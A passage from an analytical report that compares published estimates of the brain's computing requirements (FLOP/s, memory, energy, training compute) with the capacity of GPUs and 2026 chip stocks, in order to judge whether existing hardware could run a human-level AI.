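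- 10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events per second
- 10^13 to 10^15 events per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per event = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

One operation is enough to add a weight to a neuron's total, and the upper figure leaves room for complications. The same range allows each of the brain's roughly 100 billion neurons 100 to a million FLOP/s to compute whether it fires. A million FLOP/s covers the Hodgkin-Huxley model, which calculates the electric currents through a neuron's membrane. Carlsmith expects many computational neuroscientists to consider that much detail unnecessary. He thinks learning plausibly fits into the same budget. Other signals, such as chemicals that diffuse between cells, may matter for behaviour, but he expects them to add little computation because they are slower, rarer or less precise than spikes, or less clearly relevant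 to the brain's tasks.

Carlsmith's functional method starts from a part of the brain whose work a program can already approximate, and scales up. EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier, needs about 10^9 FLOP per image. People recognise about ten images a second, so running the classifier at human speed takes 10^10 FLOP/s. For his middle estimate, he assumes that a program fully as good as a person would need 100 times as much, or 10^12 FLOP/s. He also assumes that classifying images takes up 1% of the visual cortex's capacity, and therefore 0.01 to 0.1% of the brain's. Dividing 10^12 by those fractions gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. He calls both assumptions "very made-up", and other choices give results as low as 10^13 or as high as 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

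Estimates of the brain's computing power that scale up from the retina vary more widely. In an old estimate, Hans Moravec put the retina's detection of edges and motion at 10^9 calculations a second, which scales up to between 10^12 and 10^15 for the whole brain. But the retina does more than this; for example, it can anticipate motion. Deep networks that predict the retina's output need far more computing and imply 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the whole brain, though nobody has shown that the networks have to be so large.

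The limit method uses Landauer's limit, the minimum energy physically required to erase a bit of information. On the brain's 20 watts, an ideal computer could therefore perform at most about 7 × 10^21 ordinary FLOP/s, or about 10^19 with today's designs for multiplier circuits. Matching the brain could require more than this, because the brain may not work by operations that erase bits in the same way.

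Carlsmith discusses the communication method only briefly. AI Impacts, a research group, estimated how many times per second signals cross connections in the brain, and multiplied that number by the 500 to 600 FLOP that top supercomputers perform for each crossing. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, judged that the brain moves information no faster than a single V100, a data-centre GPU. Carlsmith had not checked either estimate.

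| Method | Starting point | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | synaptic events and neurons | 10^13–10^17 |
| Functional | image classifier and visual cortex | 10^13–3 × 10^17 |
| Functional | retina, edges and motion only | 10^12–10^15 |
| Functional | retina, deep-network models | 10^16–10^20 |
| Limit | 20 watts and Landauer's limit | at most 10^19–7 × 10^21 |
| Communication | comparison with one V100 | 10^14 or less |
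| Communication | comparison with supercomputers | 10^16–3 × 10^17 |

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is required. A V100 performed up to 10^14 FLOP/s and cost about $10,000, so in 2020 ten of them would have provided up to 10^15 FLOP/s for about $100,000 (own arithmetic).

That price makes the case look stronger than it is. Carlsmith assumes as much memory, bandwidth and other resources as the computation needs, and he warns that his figures can't show that any particular computer would be adequate. He also suspects that the experts he spoke to lean towards low estimates. Above all, he warns that the right software may be extremely, perhaps prohibitively, hard to create. Hardware that can run a system may also be far too weak to train it. One image classifier that Carlsmith cites needs about 10^10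 FLOP to classify an image and took about 10^19 to train.

### The case for a single gaming card

Byrnes goes much further. Like Smith, he concludes that a single chip could be enough, but he has a consumer graphics card in mind. He gives a 75% probability that one gaming PC from January 2023, with an Nvidia RTX 4090, could run a human-level AI at human speed, and 85% that a gaming PC sold in 2033 could run one at a fifth of human speed or better. He sets a high standard for human-level AI, which must match the mathematician John von Neumann's ability to do original science. But he also allows about three years for improving the algorithms once the basic method is widely known, and his estimates don't cover training.

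His calculation follows Carlsmith's mechanistic method without what he regards as its excess caution. He assumes 10^14 synapses, because the figure of 10^15 seems to come from an unexplained number in a talk and from generous rounding. At 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, that gives 10^13 to 10^14 synaptic events a second. He then allows one FLOP per event instead of up to 100, citing a model in which the dendrites of cortical neurons do little more than combine inputs with logical ANDs and ORs. The result is at most 10^14 FLOP/s, close to the RTX 4090's 8.3 × 10^13. By comparison, 108 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a median of 3 × 10^17 for a somewhat different question, which set a lower standard for human-level AI.

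Byrnes suspects that the true requirement is lower still, perhaps by a factor of 100, because a programmer who understood the cortex's algorithms would not need to simulate neurons. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers directly far faster than it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them. In December 2025 he added the example of the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990 whose processor ran at about 3 MHz. One programmer's near-perfect emulator struggled to run at full speed on a 3 GHz PC, while rougher emulators had run the same games well on 25 MHz PCs in the 1990s.

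The clock speeds of those two PCs differ by a factor of 120 (own arithmetic), close to the factor of 100 that Byrnes would like to save. But even the rough emulators needed eight times the console's clock speed. Their programmers could also find out exactly what each of the console's instructions did, while nobody has a list of instructions for a cortical column. Byrnes says he offers no justification for the factor of 100, though his figure of 10^14 doesn't depend on it.

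### Whether each neuron needs a counterpart on the chip

A commenter under the post, an engineer who works on AI chips, preferred to count individual synapses. With 68 billion neurons, 1,000 connections each and 1,000 updates a second, a brain needs 6.8 × 10^16 operations a second. Seventeen of Nvidia's H100 data-centre GPUs could supply that at full speed. However, storing the weights at one byte each would take 68 terabytes of memory, or about 960 GPUs. The commenter put the total cost at perhaps $50 million.

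Byrnes replied that a chip doesn't need a virtual neuron for every real one. In some models, the cortex represents a thing by activating a random, sparse subset of a large pool of neurons. A program could represent the same thing with a serial number. Likewise, a programmer might write one function for whatever a minicolumn does, instead of wiring up 100 virtual neurons to do it. The brain's neurons are so slow that any operation with more than a couple of sequential steps takes too long, a restriction that chips don't have.

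Nobody knows yet what that function would be, so the reply only shows that such a shortcut could exist. But existing hardware may suffice without it. The commenter pointed out that a large AI company could easily afford $50 million. If one weight and one multiplication per synapse capture what matters, existing hardware is enough even for a one-to-one copy, though a gaming PC is not.

### Fitting a mind into 24 gigabytes

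The RTX 4090 has only 24 gigabytes of memory, but Byrnes argues that a mind could fit because an adult's cortex stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of learned information, or 0.001 bits per synapse. He estimates that at least a tenth of the cortex mainly holds knowledge that a language model also has, such as vocabulary and facts about the world. Judging by the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, he guesses that one person's share of such knowledge would compress to about 10^10 bits. Ten times as much, for the whole cortex, is roughly 10 gigabytes. The card reads its memory at 1,000 gigabytes a second, so it could read all of this information 100 times a second.

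In June 2024 Byrnes raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. He did not change his probabilities. But a mind that needed 100 gigabytes would not fit in the card's own memory, and even at the card's full speed, reading it through would take a tenth of a second instead of a hundredth (own arithmetic).

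Byrnes also concedes that learning may require far more storage than the knowledge it produces. A learner may have to track a huge number of unlikely hypotheses in case one of them is true. He guesses that this matters for less than 1% of synaptic events, and that a program could use a much smaller, compressed store for the rest. This may be the weakest point of the single-card estimate, because he thinks a human-level AI would have to keep learning while it runs.

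### What a graphics card does badly

Another commenter argued that the card's rated speed is misleading even if 10^14 synaptic events a second is the right number. GPUs reach that speed only when they multiply large, dense matrices, whose entries are mostly nonzero. Even within a small region of cortex, most possible connections don't exist, so a program that stores the region as a dense matrix has to fill the gaps with zeros and multiply those as well. The commenter assumed at least ten entries for every real synapse, or 10^15 in total, each updated 100 times a second. That requires 10^17 FLOP/s, more than 1,000 times what the RTX 4090 can perform.

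Storing only the real synapses avoids the zeros, but memory traffic then becomes the limit. When a GPU processes many inputs at once, it fetches each weight once and uses it for all of them. A single mind is in only one state at a time, so the GPU uses each weight only once per fetch, and its arithmetic circuits are idle most of the time. The commenter estimates about one byte of traffic per operation, or 10^14 bytes a second for 10^14 operations a second. One RTX 4090 can read 10^12 bytes a second, so this would take about 100 cards. Holding 10^14 synapses in memory at one byte each would take more than 4,000 cards (own arithmetic).

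If Byrnes is right that the brain contains far less than 10^14 bytes of information, both problems disappear. The commenter objected that storing information more compactly means using more computation to access it. A compressed network has to use all of its parameters at every step, whereas a large, sparse one can look up the few it needs. The brain may therefore use extra synapses to save operations, and compressing its contents would increase the number of operations.

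Byrnes replied that if the brain's layout saves operations, the brain should get more thinking out of each FLOP than GPT-3 does. He estimates that one forward and one backward pass through GPT-3 take 3 × 10^11 FLOP in total, and treats the pair as roughly one thought. If the cortex runs at 10^14 FLOP/s, a tenth of it handles language and related concepts, and a thought takes 0.3 seconds, then that tenth uses 3 × 10^12 FLOP per thought. On these figures, GPT-3 needs a tenth as many operations per thought as the brain, the opposite of what the objection implies.

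The commenter estimated the double pass at nearly 8 × 10^11 FLOP, assumed 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the brain, and concluded that the two are about equal. The usual rule of six operations per parameter gives about 10^12 for GPT-3's 175 billion parameters (own arithmetic), which also suggests the two are roughly equal. The comparison is loose because one pass through GPT-3 produces only a word or part of a word, which few people would call a thought.

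Byrnes's reply gives some reason to doubt that compression would greatly increase the number of operations. It does little to answer the point about fetching weights, because it counts only operations. His case for a single card therefore depends heavily on the claim that a mind's knowledge fits into tens of gigabytes, and he lists confusion about memory among the most likely ways he could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more. The top item on that list is that researchers may miss some important principle the brain uses and make up for it with brute force. They could then need more operations than the brain does, since the brain's operation count is an upper bound only if their algorithms are as good as the brain's.

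### A thousand GPUs for a thousand minds

Byrnes lowered his probabilities a little after Jacob Cannell, who has written at length about the brain's efficiency, criticised a draft of the post. Cannell agrees that a single GPU can do about as much arithmetic as a brain, but he thinks a human-level AI needs a network with about as many connections as the brain has. A 2021 GPU has less than a thousandth of the memory needed to hold such a network, so the network has to be spread over about 1,000 GPUs.

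He avoids the traffic problem by running about 1,000 copies of the mind at once. The copies share the same weights but think about different things, so each GPU can fetch a weight once and use it for every copy. This turns the work back into the dense multiplication that GPUs do well. The machine would draw about a megawatt, or 1 kilowatt per mind. That is 50 times the brain's 20 watts, but at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour it costs only 10 cents an hour (own arithmetic). Byrnes also thinks the difference is unimportant, because even a machine that used 1,000 times as much power as a brain would need only about $2 of electricity an hour.

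Speed is harder to achieve. Each copy has the equivalent of one GPU, which performs about 10^15 low-precision operations a second on Cannell's figures. A full pass through 10^14 synapses takes 2 × 10^14 operations, so each copy could update its whole network only five times a second. At 100 updates a second, the machine would need 20,000 GPUs and about 20 megawatts, or 20 kilowatts per mind (own arithmetic throughout). Skipping inactive synapses would avoid most of these operations, but different synapses would be inactive in each copy, so the copies could share fewer of the fetched weights. Even so, 20 megawatts is well within the capacity of existing data centres.

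Cannell concludes that the bottleneck is knowledge of algorithms. He argues that if researchers understood the rest of how the brain works, they could already train a population of human-level minds on GPUs. Carlsmith also separates hardware from software, but Cannell is much more confident that the software is within reach.

Cannell also claims that the brain is already close to the physical limits on energy efficiency for a conventional computer. Critics reply that he compares the energy a brain and a chip need for the same brain-like operations, which doesn't show how many of those operations thinking requires. Brains and brain-sized networks could both be wasteful by orders of magnitude, in which case 1,000 GPUs would be far more than necessary. If he is right about the limits, future chips won't be able to run a brain-sized network on much less energy than a brain uses. His estimate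 for existing GPUs doesn't depend on those limits, because he derives it from the size of the network and the memory and speed of chips already on sale.

### Why an AI's energy use need not follow the brain's

Even Cannell's estimate of a kilowatt per mind is based on the brain's synapses. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, doubts that anyone can infer an AI's energy use from a brain's. *Energetics of the Brain and AI* (Sandberg, 2016) responds to the physicist Lawrence Krauss, who had argued that a computer with the capabilities of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, about half of the power humanity uses.

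Sandberg comments that assuming a number of operations and then calculating the energy "will give you any answer you want". He works backwards from Krauss's 10 terawatts. At 25 nanojoules per operation, his average for the world's computers, that would power 4 × 10^20 operations a second, which is more than most estimates for the brain. A good graphics card of the time used 0.04 nanojoules per operation. At that efficiency, Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s would need 40 kilowatts, 250 million times less than Krauss's figure (own arithmetic).

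He sees several ways a newly designed AI could save energy. Simulating a millisecond of a neuron's activity takes about 1,200 operations with the full Hodgkin-Huxley equations, but only 13 with a simpler model that may reproduce the behaviour well enough. Special-purpose chips can cut energy use by another factor of 10 to 100. The largest savings could come from not simulating neurons at all. A computer sorts a list of 1,000 items in microseconds, while a person needs about an hour, because people have to represent each item in a slow and redundant way. If an AI could handle ideas as directly as a computer handles the items on a list, its energy use would depend on the number of high-level steps it took rather than on billions of neural firings.

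Physics hardly limits such savings. Sandberg cites a model in which a network of neurons loses about one bit of information per spike. For 100 billion neurons that each fire once a second, the minimum power needed to erase those bits is less than a billionth of a watt. He calls this a very weak bound, and it applies only to systems that imitate the brain's small-scale dynamics.

Sorting is a favourable example because programmers know a short, exact procedure for it, whereas nobody knows one for noticing the flaw in an argument or coming up with a good experiment. Sandberg accepts that the savings are uncertain. He thinks the brain proves only that a system that efficient is possible, and that other systems could be far more or far less efficient. This answers Krauss well, but it also means that the brain's 20 watts are no evidence that human-level AI will run on a desktop computer.

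### A small network in place of each column

In another online discussion, a participant applied the same idea to cortical columns, proposing to replace each simulated column with a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with perhaps 10,000 or 100,000 parameters. The participant guessed that this would preserve 80 to 90% of the effective capacity, and expected that setting up the connections between columns would be harder.

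The proposal doesn't make clear how large a column is, and the total depends on column size far more than on anything else. The table multiplies the size of the stand-in network by three column counts, assuming one byte per parameter, two operations per parameter in each update, and 100 updates a second. It leaves out the links between columns. All the totals are this report's own calculations.

| Unit replaced | Number of units | Parameters | Memory | FLOP/s |
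|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkins's column | 150,000 | 1.5–15 billion | 1.5–15 GB | 3 × 10^11–3 × 10^12 |
| Hypercolumn | 2 million | 20–200 billion | 20–200 GB | 4 × 10^12–4 × 10^13 |
| Minicolumn | 200 million | 2–20 trillion | 2–20 TB | 4 × 10^14–4 × 10^15 |

With Hawkins's columns, the whole cortex would fit into the memory of one RTX 4090, although at the upper end of the range the card could manage only about 67 updates a second. Memory traffic would raise the requirement to at most a few dozen cards with hypercolumns, and to between 200 and 2,000 with minicolumns (own arithmetic). The lower minicolumn estimate, 2 trillion parameters, matches eBrain II, which also stores 10,000 entries per minicolumn and 2 trillion in total. The networks standing in for the columns are densely connected internally, so GPUs would run them more efficiently than a sparse copy of the cortex.

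The smallest totals require the most drastic simplification. One of Hawkins's columns has 500 million synapses, so each parameter would have to replace 5,000 to 50,000 of them. In a minicolumn, each parameter would have to replace 5 to 50 synapses, assuming the cortex has 100 trillion synapses (own arithmetic).

No experiment supports the proposed size of the stand-in network, and the data for one would be hard to get, because Carlsmith reports that neuroscientists can't reliably measure how even one neuron turns inputs into outputs during live behaviour. He mentions a deep-network model of a single neuron that could imply about 10^21 FLOP/s for the whole brain. That is 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron, or 500 times what the largest stand-in would use for a minicolumn of 100 neurons (own arithmetic). But the deep network is meant to reproduce the neuron's behaviour in fine detail, while a stand-in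 would only have to preserve whatever the rest of the system uses.

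## The view that present hardware falls short

Existing hardware looks much less adequate if a brain runs at 10^21 FLOP/s, as the deep-network model of a neuron could imply. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* (2023), written for an Open Philanthropy contest, bioinformatician Ari Allyn-Feuer and physicist Ted Sanders put the brain at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s. They estimate a 0.4% chance that by 2043 AI will be able to do almost any job for at most $25 an hour, their figure for what a person would charge.

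That figure is the product of ten probabilities, only two of which directly concern computing hardware. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give a 16% chance that a capable AI becomes cheap enough to run, and a 46% chance that industry then produces enough chips and electricity. The other eight cover algorithms, speed of learning, robots, and possible causes of delay such as war or regulation. Raising both hardware probabilities to 100% would increase the forecast to only about 5% (own arithmetic). The forecast is therefore poor evidence about hardware, and the estimates behind the two hardware steps are more useful.

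### Where the 16% comes from

In comments under the paper's forum post, Christiano interprets its brain estimate as 1 million to 10 million FLOP for each spike arriving at a synapse, whereas Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100. If 10^14 synapses each receive one spike a second, the higher range gives 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s (own arithmetic). That range assumes that neurons and synapses do a great deal of computing internally, and Christiano notes that the paper cites the computation needed to learn a fairly precise model of one neuron.

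On this basis, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders judge today's chips to be about 100,000 times less efficient than the brain, in both money and energy. They expect chips to improve by at most 100-fold in 15 years. For the AI to cost less than $25 an hour, its software would therefore have to use about 1,000 times less computing than the brain.

They give an 80% chance that an AI's computing needs will fall within four orders of magnitude of the brain's. If that describes a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance of a saving of 1,000 times or more is about 17%, close to their 16%. But the result depends heavily on where the curve is centred. If the centre is Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s instead, the same calculation gives nearly 80% (own arithmetic).

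### One AI or 300 million

For the step about chip production, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use 10^16 to 10^18 FLOP/s per AI. This is far below their figure for the brain, 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, probably because the step assumes that the AI is already affordable. A thousandfold saving would reduce the brain figure to 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s.

Their totals, which start at about 2 billion H100s, are for a whole workforce rather than a single human-level AI. They work out to between 7 and 700 H100s per AI. At seven each, 2 billion H100s could run nearly 300 million AIs. Working day and night, those could replace more than a billion people with 40-hour weeks (own arithmetic).

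The table converts the estimates into hardware requirements. It assumes that an H100 performs 1.4 × 10^15 operations a second, which is between Nvidia's ratings for 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic. It also assumes 60 chips per wafer and 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networks. The hardware figures are this report's own calculations.

| Task | Requirement | H100s | Wafers | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
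| Run one affordable AI | 10^16–10^18 FLOP/s | 7–700 | 0.1–12 | 14 kW–1.4 MW |
| Run one AI at the brain's estimated rate | 10^20–10^21 FLOP/s | 70,000–700,000 | 1,200–12,000 | 140 MW–1.4 GW |
| Run 300 million affordable AIs | 3 × 10^24–3 × 10^26 FLOP/s | 2–200 billion | 33 million–3.3 billion | 4,000–400,000 GW |
| Train one AI in a year | 3 × 10^30–3 × 10^35 FLOP in total | 70 million–7 trillion | 1.2 million–120 billion | 140 GW–14 million GW |

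Seven H100s fit into one standard server, which holds eight. By the lower estimate, then, one machine is enough, though not the gaming PC that Byrnes has in mind, since 10^16 FLOP/s is about 120 times what his card can do. Even the upper estimate is fewer GPUs than Cannell's 1,000.

Without the thousandfold saving, a single AI would occupy a very large data centre. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour per H100, it would cost $210,000 to $2.1 million an hour (own arithmetic), which is too much for ordinary work. But the claim that existing hardware suffices sets no limit on cost. For raw arithmetic, the claim holds even at the high brain estimate, provided the software can spread one mind over that many chips.

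### The cost of training

Training is a much greater obstacle. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that training an early human-level AI would take 3 × 10^30 to 3 × 10^35 operations. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23, one ten-millionth of the lower figure. At their estimate of the brain's speed, a person's brain performs 10^29 to 10^30 operations in its first thirty years (this report's calculation). The low end of the training range is a little above that, and the high end allows for an AI that learns hundreds of thousands of times less efficiently than a person.

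Estimates of the compute needed for training span five orders of magnitude, so they support very different conclusions. The 2 billion H100s needed for the smallest workforce could complete the smallest estimated training run in under two weeks, but would take about 3,400 years to complete the largest (own arithmetic).

Adding chips may not shorten training proportionally, either. Sanders points out that a program can learn the board game Go quickly because a computer can simulate and score the game with little computation. Self-driving cars, however, have to learn partly on real roads, with expensive human supervision. Extra processors don't help much when an AI must see the consequences of one action before trying the next.

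Christiano thinks this bottleneck is much smaller. AI systems can run tens of thousands of copies in parallel, and he considers it extremely likely that 10,000 copies would cut the learning time at least tenfold. People learn most physical skills within ten years, so on his figures an AI that learned as well as a person would need about a year. His reply addresses elapsed time but not the total number of operations, which parallel copies don't reduce.

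He also doubts that the total is a fixed requirement. He thinks the methods of 2013 could have done more or less anything that machine learning could do in 2023, given much more computing and some adjustment. Another commenter gave existing algorithms roughly an 80% chance of producing a human-level AI from a training run of 10^50 operations. That number of operations is about 300 trillion times the top of the paper's range (own arithmetic), so the estimate doesn't contradict the range, but it illustrates that better algorithms and more computing can substitute for each other.

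### Why chips might stop getting cheaper

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect the 100-fold improvement in chips to come mostly from better designs, because they see no successor to the transistor that could arrive in time. They argue that the transistor's energy efficiency is already close to well-understood physical limits, so even AI researchers would struggle to speed up progress.

One of these limits, which Sanders studied for his doctorate, concerns voltage. At room temperature, an ordinary transistor needs at least 60 millivolts at its gate to change its current tenfold, so reducing the current by a factor of 100,000 takes at least 300 millivolts. Lowering the supply voltage used to be one of the best ways to save power, but designers can no longer lower it much without making the transistors leak more when they are off.

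Unless each operation uses much less energy, a larger AI workforce needs proportionally more power stations. The lower figure in the table, 4,000 gigawatts, exceeds the world's average electricity output of about 3,500. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think that chip factories could easily supply 100,000 wafers but almost certainly not a billion, partly because investors would have to commit enormous sums before they knew what the AIs would earn.

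Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that an AI can't help design the chips or build the factories needed for its own training. Only its predecessors can, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders don't expect them to cause an explosion in the construction of chip factories and power plants. The argument is right about hardware, but a predecessor good at research could instead find algorithms that need less of it. Christiano expects automated research to bring human-level AI much closer, and he and Sanders agree that their biggest disagreement is probably about how fast AI will improve itself.

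### Is a synaptic event worth a million operations?

Christiano is most sceptical of the brain estimate. He argues that programs already matched people on a range of measurable visual tasks, even though the estimate implies that copying the human visual cortex would take millions of times more computing than anyone had ever used. Robots controlled by a few hundred thousand artificial neurons could walk and grasp about as competently as insects, but by the same estimate they should have been less capable than a nematode worm.

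Sanders replied that he and Allyn-Feuer don't believe AI must match the brain's computing to match its performance. They accept that AI is already far better than people at some tasks, and they expect the first human-level systems to be expensive and uneven. This is consistent with their wide distribution, but if vision takes millions of times less computing than the brain figure suggests, they need a reason to think other abilities won't. Perhaps the best available reason is their demanding target, because an AI that does nearly every job needs enough hardware for the hardest one.

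Christiano also checked the estimate against Landauer's limit, about 3 × 10^-21 joules per erased bit. If each of 10^20 operations a second erased 16 bits, the brain would need about 5 of its 20 watts for erasing bits alone. At 10^21 operations a second it would need 48 watts, more than it has (own arithmetic).

Sanders denied that brains run at that physical limit and questioned the 16 bits. A computer that multiplies two numbers and keeps one of them along with the product needn't lose any information. This is a fair objection to treating the calculation as a proof. But a brain that performed 10^21 such operations a second would have to avoid most of the erasures that ordinary computers make, and neither side offers evidence that brains do this.

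### Multiplying steps that can make up for one another

A more general criticism is that multiplying the probabilities assumes success requires good luck with every factor. But a program that needs a tenth of the computing can run on chips that are ten times worse. Christiano compares the method to asking whether the sum of five independent random quantities will be above average. Multiplying the 50% chances that each is above its own average gives about 3%, but the sum has a 50% chance because a high value can make up for a low one.

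Sanders answered that multiplying their probabilities is valid because each one assumes success in the earlier steps. Christiano replied that this doesn't help, and his example supports him, because even with conditional probabilities the product is only the chance that all five quantities are above average. Multiplying is correct if every step is necessary, so the two are arguing about which steps are necessary.

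The objection hardly applies to the 16% estimate, which already combines software needs with chip improvements, so a surplus in one can offset a shortfall in the other. Christiano acknowledged that he had at first been unfair to this part of the paper. The objection applies better to the 60% estimate for inventing the algorithms, which Sanders defines as algorithms that can learn nearly any human task with realistic time and computing. Because the 16% also covers whether the computing is realistic, the forecast may partly count the same difficulty twice. Dropping the 60% would raise the result from 0.4% to only about 0.7% (own arithmetic).

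### The forecast against the hardware of 2026

By January 2026, the AI chips sold worldwide had the combined capacity of more than 15 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. If each AI needs 7 to 700 H100s, these chips could run between 21,000 and 2.1 million AIs (own arithmetic), which is far fewer than 300 million but far more than one. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* reports that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of this computing power at the end of 2025. On average, each company had the equivalent of about 2 million H100s, enough for roughly 3,000 AIs even if each AI needs 700 (own arithmetic).

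Even the smallest training run in the forecast would take all 15 million H100-equivalents, running at full speed, about four and a half years, and the largest would take 100,000 times as long (own arithmetic).

However, the stock of chips is growing quickly. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that total capacity was doubling every seven months. In October, Epoch AI found that the computing power of chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which means it doubled about every nine months. If the stock kept doubling every seven to nine months, it would reach 2 billion H100-equivalents in 2030 or 2031 (own arithmetic), more than a decade before the forecast's deadline. Investors' reluctance has so far slowed growth less than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders feared, and Epoch reported in February that computing already made up most of AI companies' expenses.

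Their expectation about chip efficiency has held up better. A 100-fold gain in 15 years requires about a 2.5-fold gain every three years. By Nvidia's ratings, the B300 of 2025 performs a little over twice as many 8-bit operations a second as the H100 of 2022, but uses up to twice the power. It reaches the required pace only with 4-bit arithmetic, which the H100 lacks and which may be too imprecise for some work. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped TPUs, Google's AI chips, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s, twice as much as in the previous quarter. The number of chips rose by about 65%, so the average chip was only about 20% more powerful (own arithmetic). One quarter of shipments from one supplier is weak evidence, but it fits their view that growth now depends mainly on making more chips.

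The power supply has grown too, although published figures differ. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives more than 10 gigawatts for the installed hardware. In a headline that month, Epoch compared AI's power capacity to the peak demand of New York State, about 30 gigawatts. The higher figure probably includes cooling and other equipment, and works out at 2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

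At that rate, 2 billion H100-equivalents in 2031 would need more electricity than the world now produces. If chips became more efficient at the pace Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allow, they would still need about 900 gigawatts, a quarter of world output (own arithmetic). Power is therefore likely to slow growth in the number of chips well before a workforce of that size exists. A single AI at the top of their range would need 1.4 megawatts, about 0.005% of the capacity already installed.

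## How much of a column has to be reproduced

Carlsmith estimates 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain, while Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's range goes up to 10^21. The difference comes mainly from their assumptions about how much computing a neuron does between receiving spikes and firing one of its own.

If only a few summary quantities matter, such as a neuron's total input, a model can leave out the finer detail beneath them. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom call this property scale separation in their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation. Computers have it, because a program can emulate a machine's logic without tracking the currents in its wires, but turbulent fluids don't, because small eddies change the large ones. Nobody knows whether the cortex has it, or at what level.

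### The cost of each level of detail

Of the common spiking models, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron needs the least computation. It tracks one variable, the neuron's voltage. Inputs push the voltage up or down, and between inputs it drifts back toward its resting level. When the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) puts the computation required at 4 to 40 operations per millisecond. A Hodgkin-Huxley neuron also tracks the channels that let sodium and potassium through the membrane, which takes from a few hundred operations to well over a thousand.

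Modellers represent active dendrites at this level by dividing the neuron into compartments, each with its own voltage and channels. The computation required rises roughly in proportion to the number of compartments. Some models have thousands, but Zanichelli and colleagues cite Carlsmith as saying that two to five are often enough to capture how the dendrites and the cell body affect each other.

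Simulating the 80,000 neurons of one cortical microcircuit takes between 0.3 and 3 billion operations a second with integrate-and-fire models. Hodgkin-Huxley models take about 100 billion with one compartment per neuron and about 500 billion with five (my calculation, assuming 1,200 operations per compartment per millisecond).

The amount of computation the synapses need depends on when the program updates them. In event-driven simulation, the program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, so the microcircuit's 900 million synaptic events a second need 900 million updates. A program that updates every synapse every 0.1 milliseconds makes 3 trillion updates a second, over 3,000 times as many (own arithmetic). eBrain II's lazy evaluation is a version of event-driven simulation.

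The most detailed simulations track individual atoms. They usually cover picoseconds to nanoseconds of biological time, and a few microseconds at most, whereas an ion channel can take milliseconds to open. Zanichelli and colleagues expect such simulations to supply measurements for simpler models rather than to simulate a brain.

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the requirements for a whole human brain at most of these levels. The last two columns of the table scale their figures down to one microcircuit, which has 300 million synapses, compared with the 10^15 they assume for the whole brain. An asterisk marks figures calculated for this report.

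| What the model tracks | Brain, FLOP/s | Brain, memory | Microcircuit, FLOP/s* | Microcircuit, memory* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average firing rates of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 50 TB | 3 × 10^8 | 15 MB |
| Spikes of single neurons | 10^18 | 8,000 TB | 3 × 10^11 | 2.4 GB |
| Ion channels and voltages in compartments | 10^22 | 10,000 TB | 3 × 10^15 | 3 GB |
| Also metabolites and neurotransmitters | 10^25 | 1 million TB | 3 × 10^18 | 300 GB |
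| Also proteins and gene activity | 10^26 | 10 million TB | 3 × 10^19 | 3 TB |
| Also where protein complexes are in the cell | 10^30 | 1 billion TB | 3 × 10^23 | 300 TB |
| Single molecules | 10^43 | 3.1 × 10^14 TB | 3 × 10^36 | 93 million TB |

People usually quote the roadmap's range as 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s, which excludes simulating individual molecules. Sandberg and Bostrom call their inputs order-of-magnitude guesses, and two of the results are doubtful even on those inputs. For spiking neurons, 10^15 connections times 10 operations times 1,000 steps a second is 10^19, but the printed total is 10^18. For ion channels, the table lists 1,000 operations per millisecond for each compartment, which gives 10^21, but the printed total is ten times higher because it applies them to every 0.1-millisecond step. With both corrections, a model with ion channels needs 100 times as much computing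 as one with only spiking neurons, instead of 10,000 times (own arithmetic).

One microcircuit needs 2.4 gigabytes of memory with simple spiking neurons and 3 with ion channels. The difference is small because synapses take up most of the space either way. The forum post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* allows about 100 bits per synapse, which comes to 3.75 gigabytes per microcircuit (own arithmetic). A designer limited mainly by synapse storage can therefore decide later whether to model ion channels, at least until metabolites are included.

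The 15 million H100-equivalents in the world in January 2026 could perform about 2 × 10^22 operations a second. That is twice the roadmap's figure for ion channels and 1/500 of its figure for metabolites (own arithmetic). In an informal poll at the workshop behind the roadmap, most participants expected an emulation to need a level of detail somewhere between spiking neurons and metabolites. Existing hardware could therefore be ample or far too slow, depending on which level in that range is needed. Two participants thought an early emulation might need the states or locations of protein complexes, and that later versions could drop most of this detail once researchers knew what mattered.

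### The 2025 recalculation

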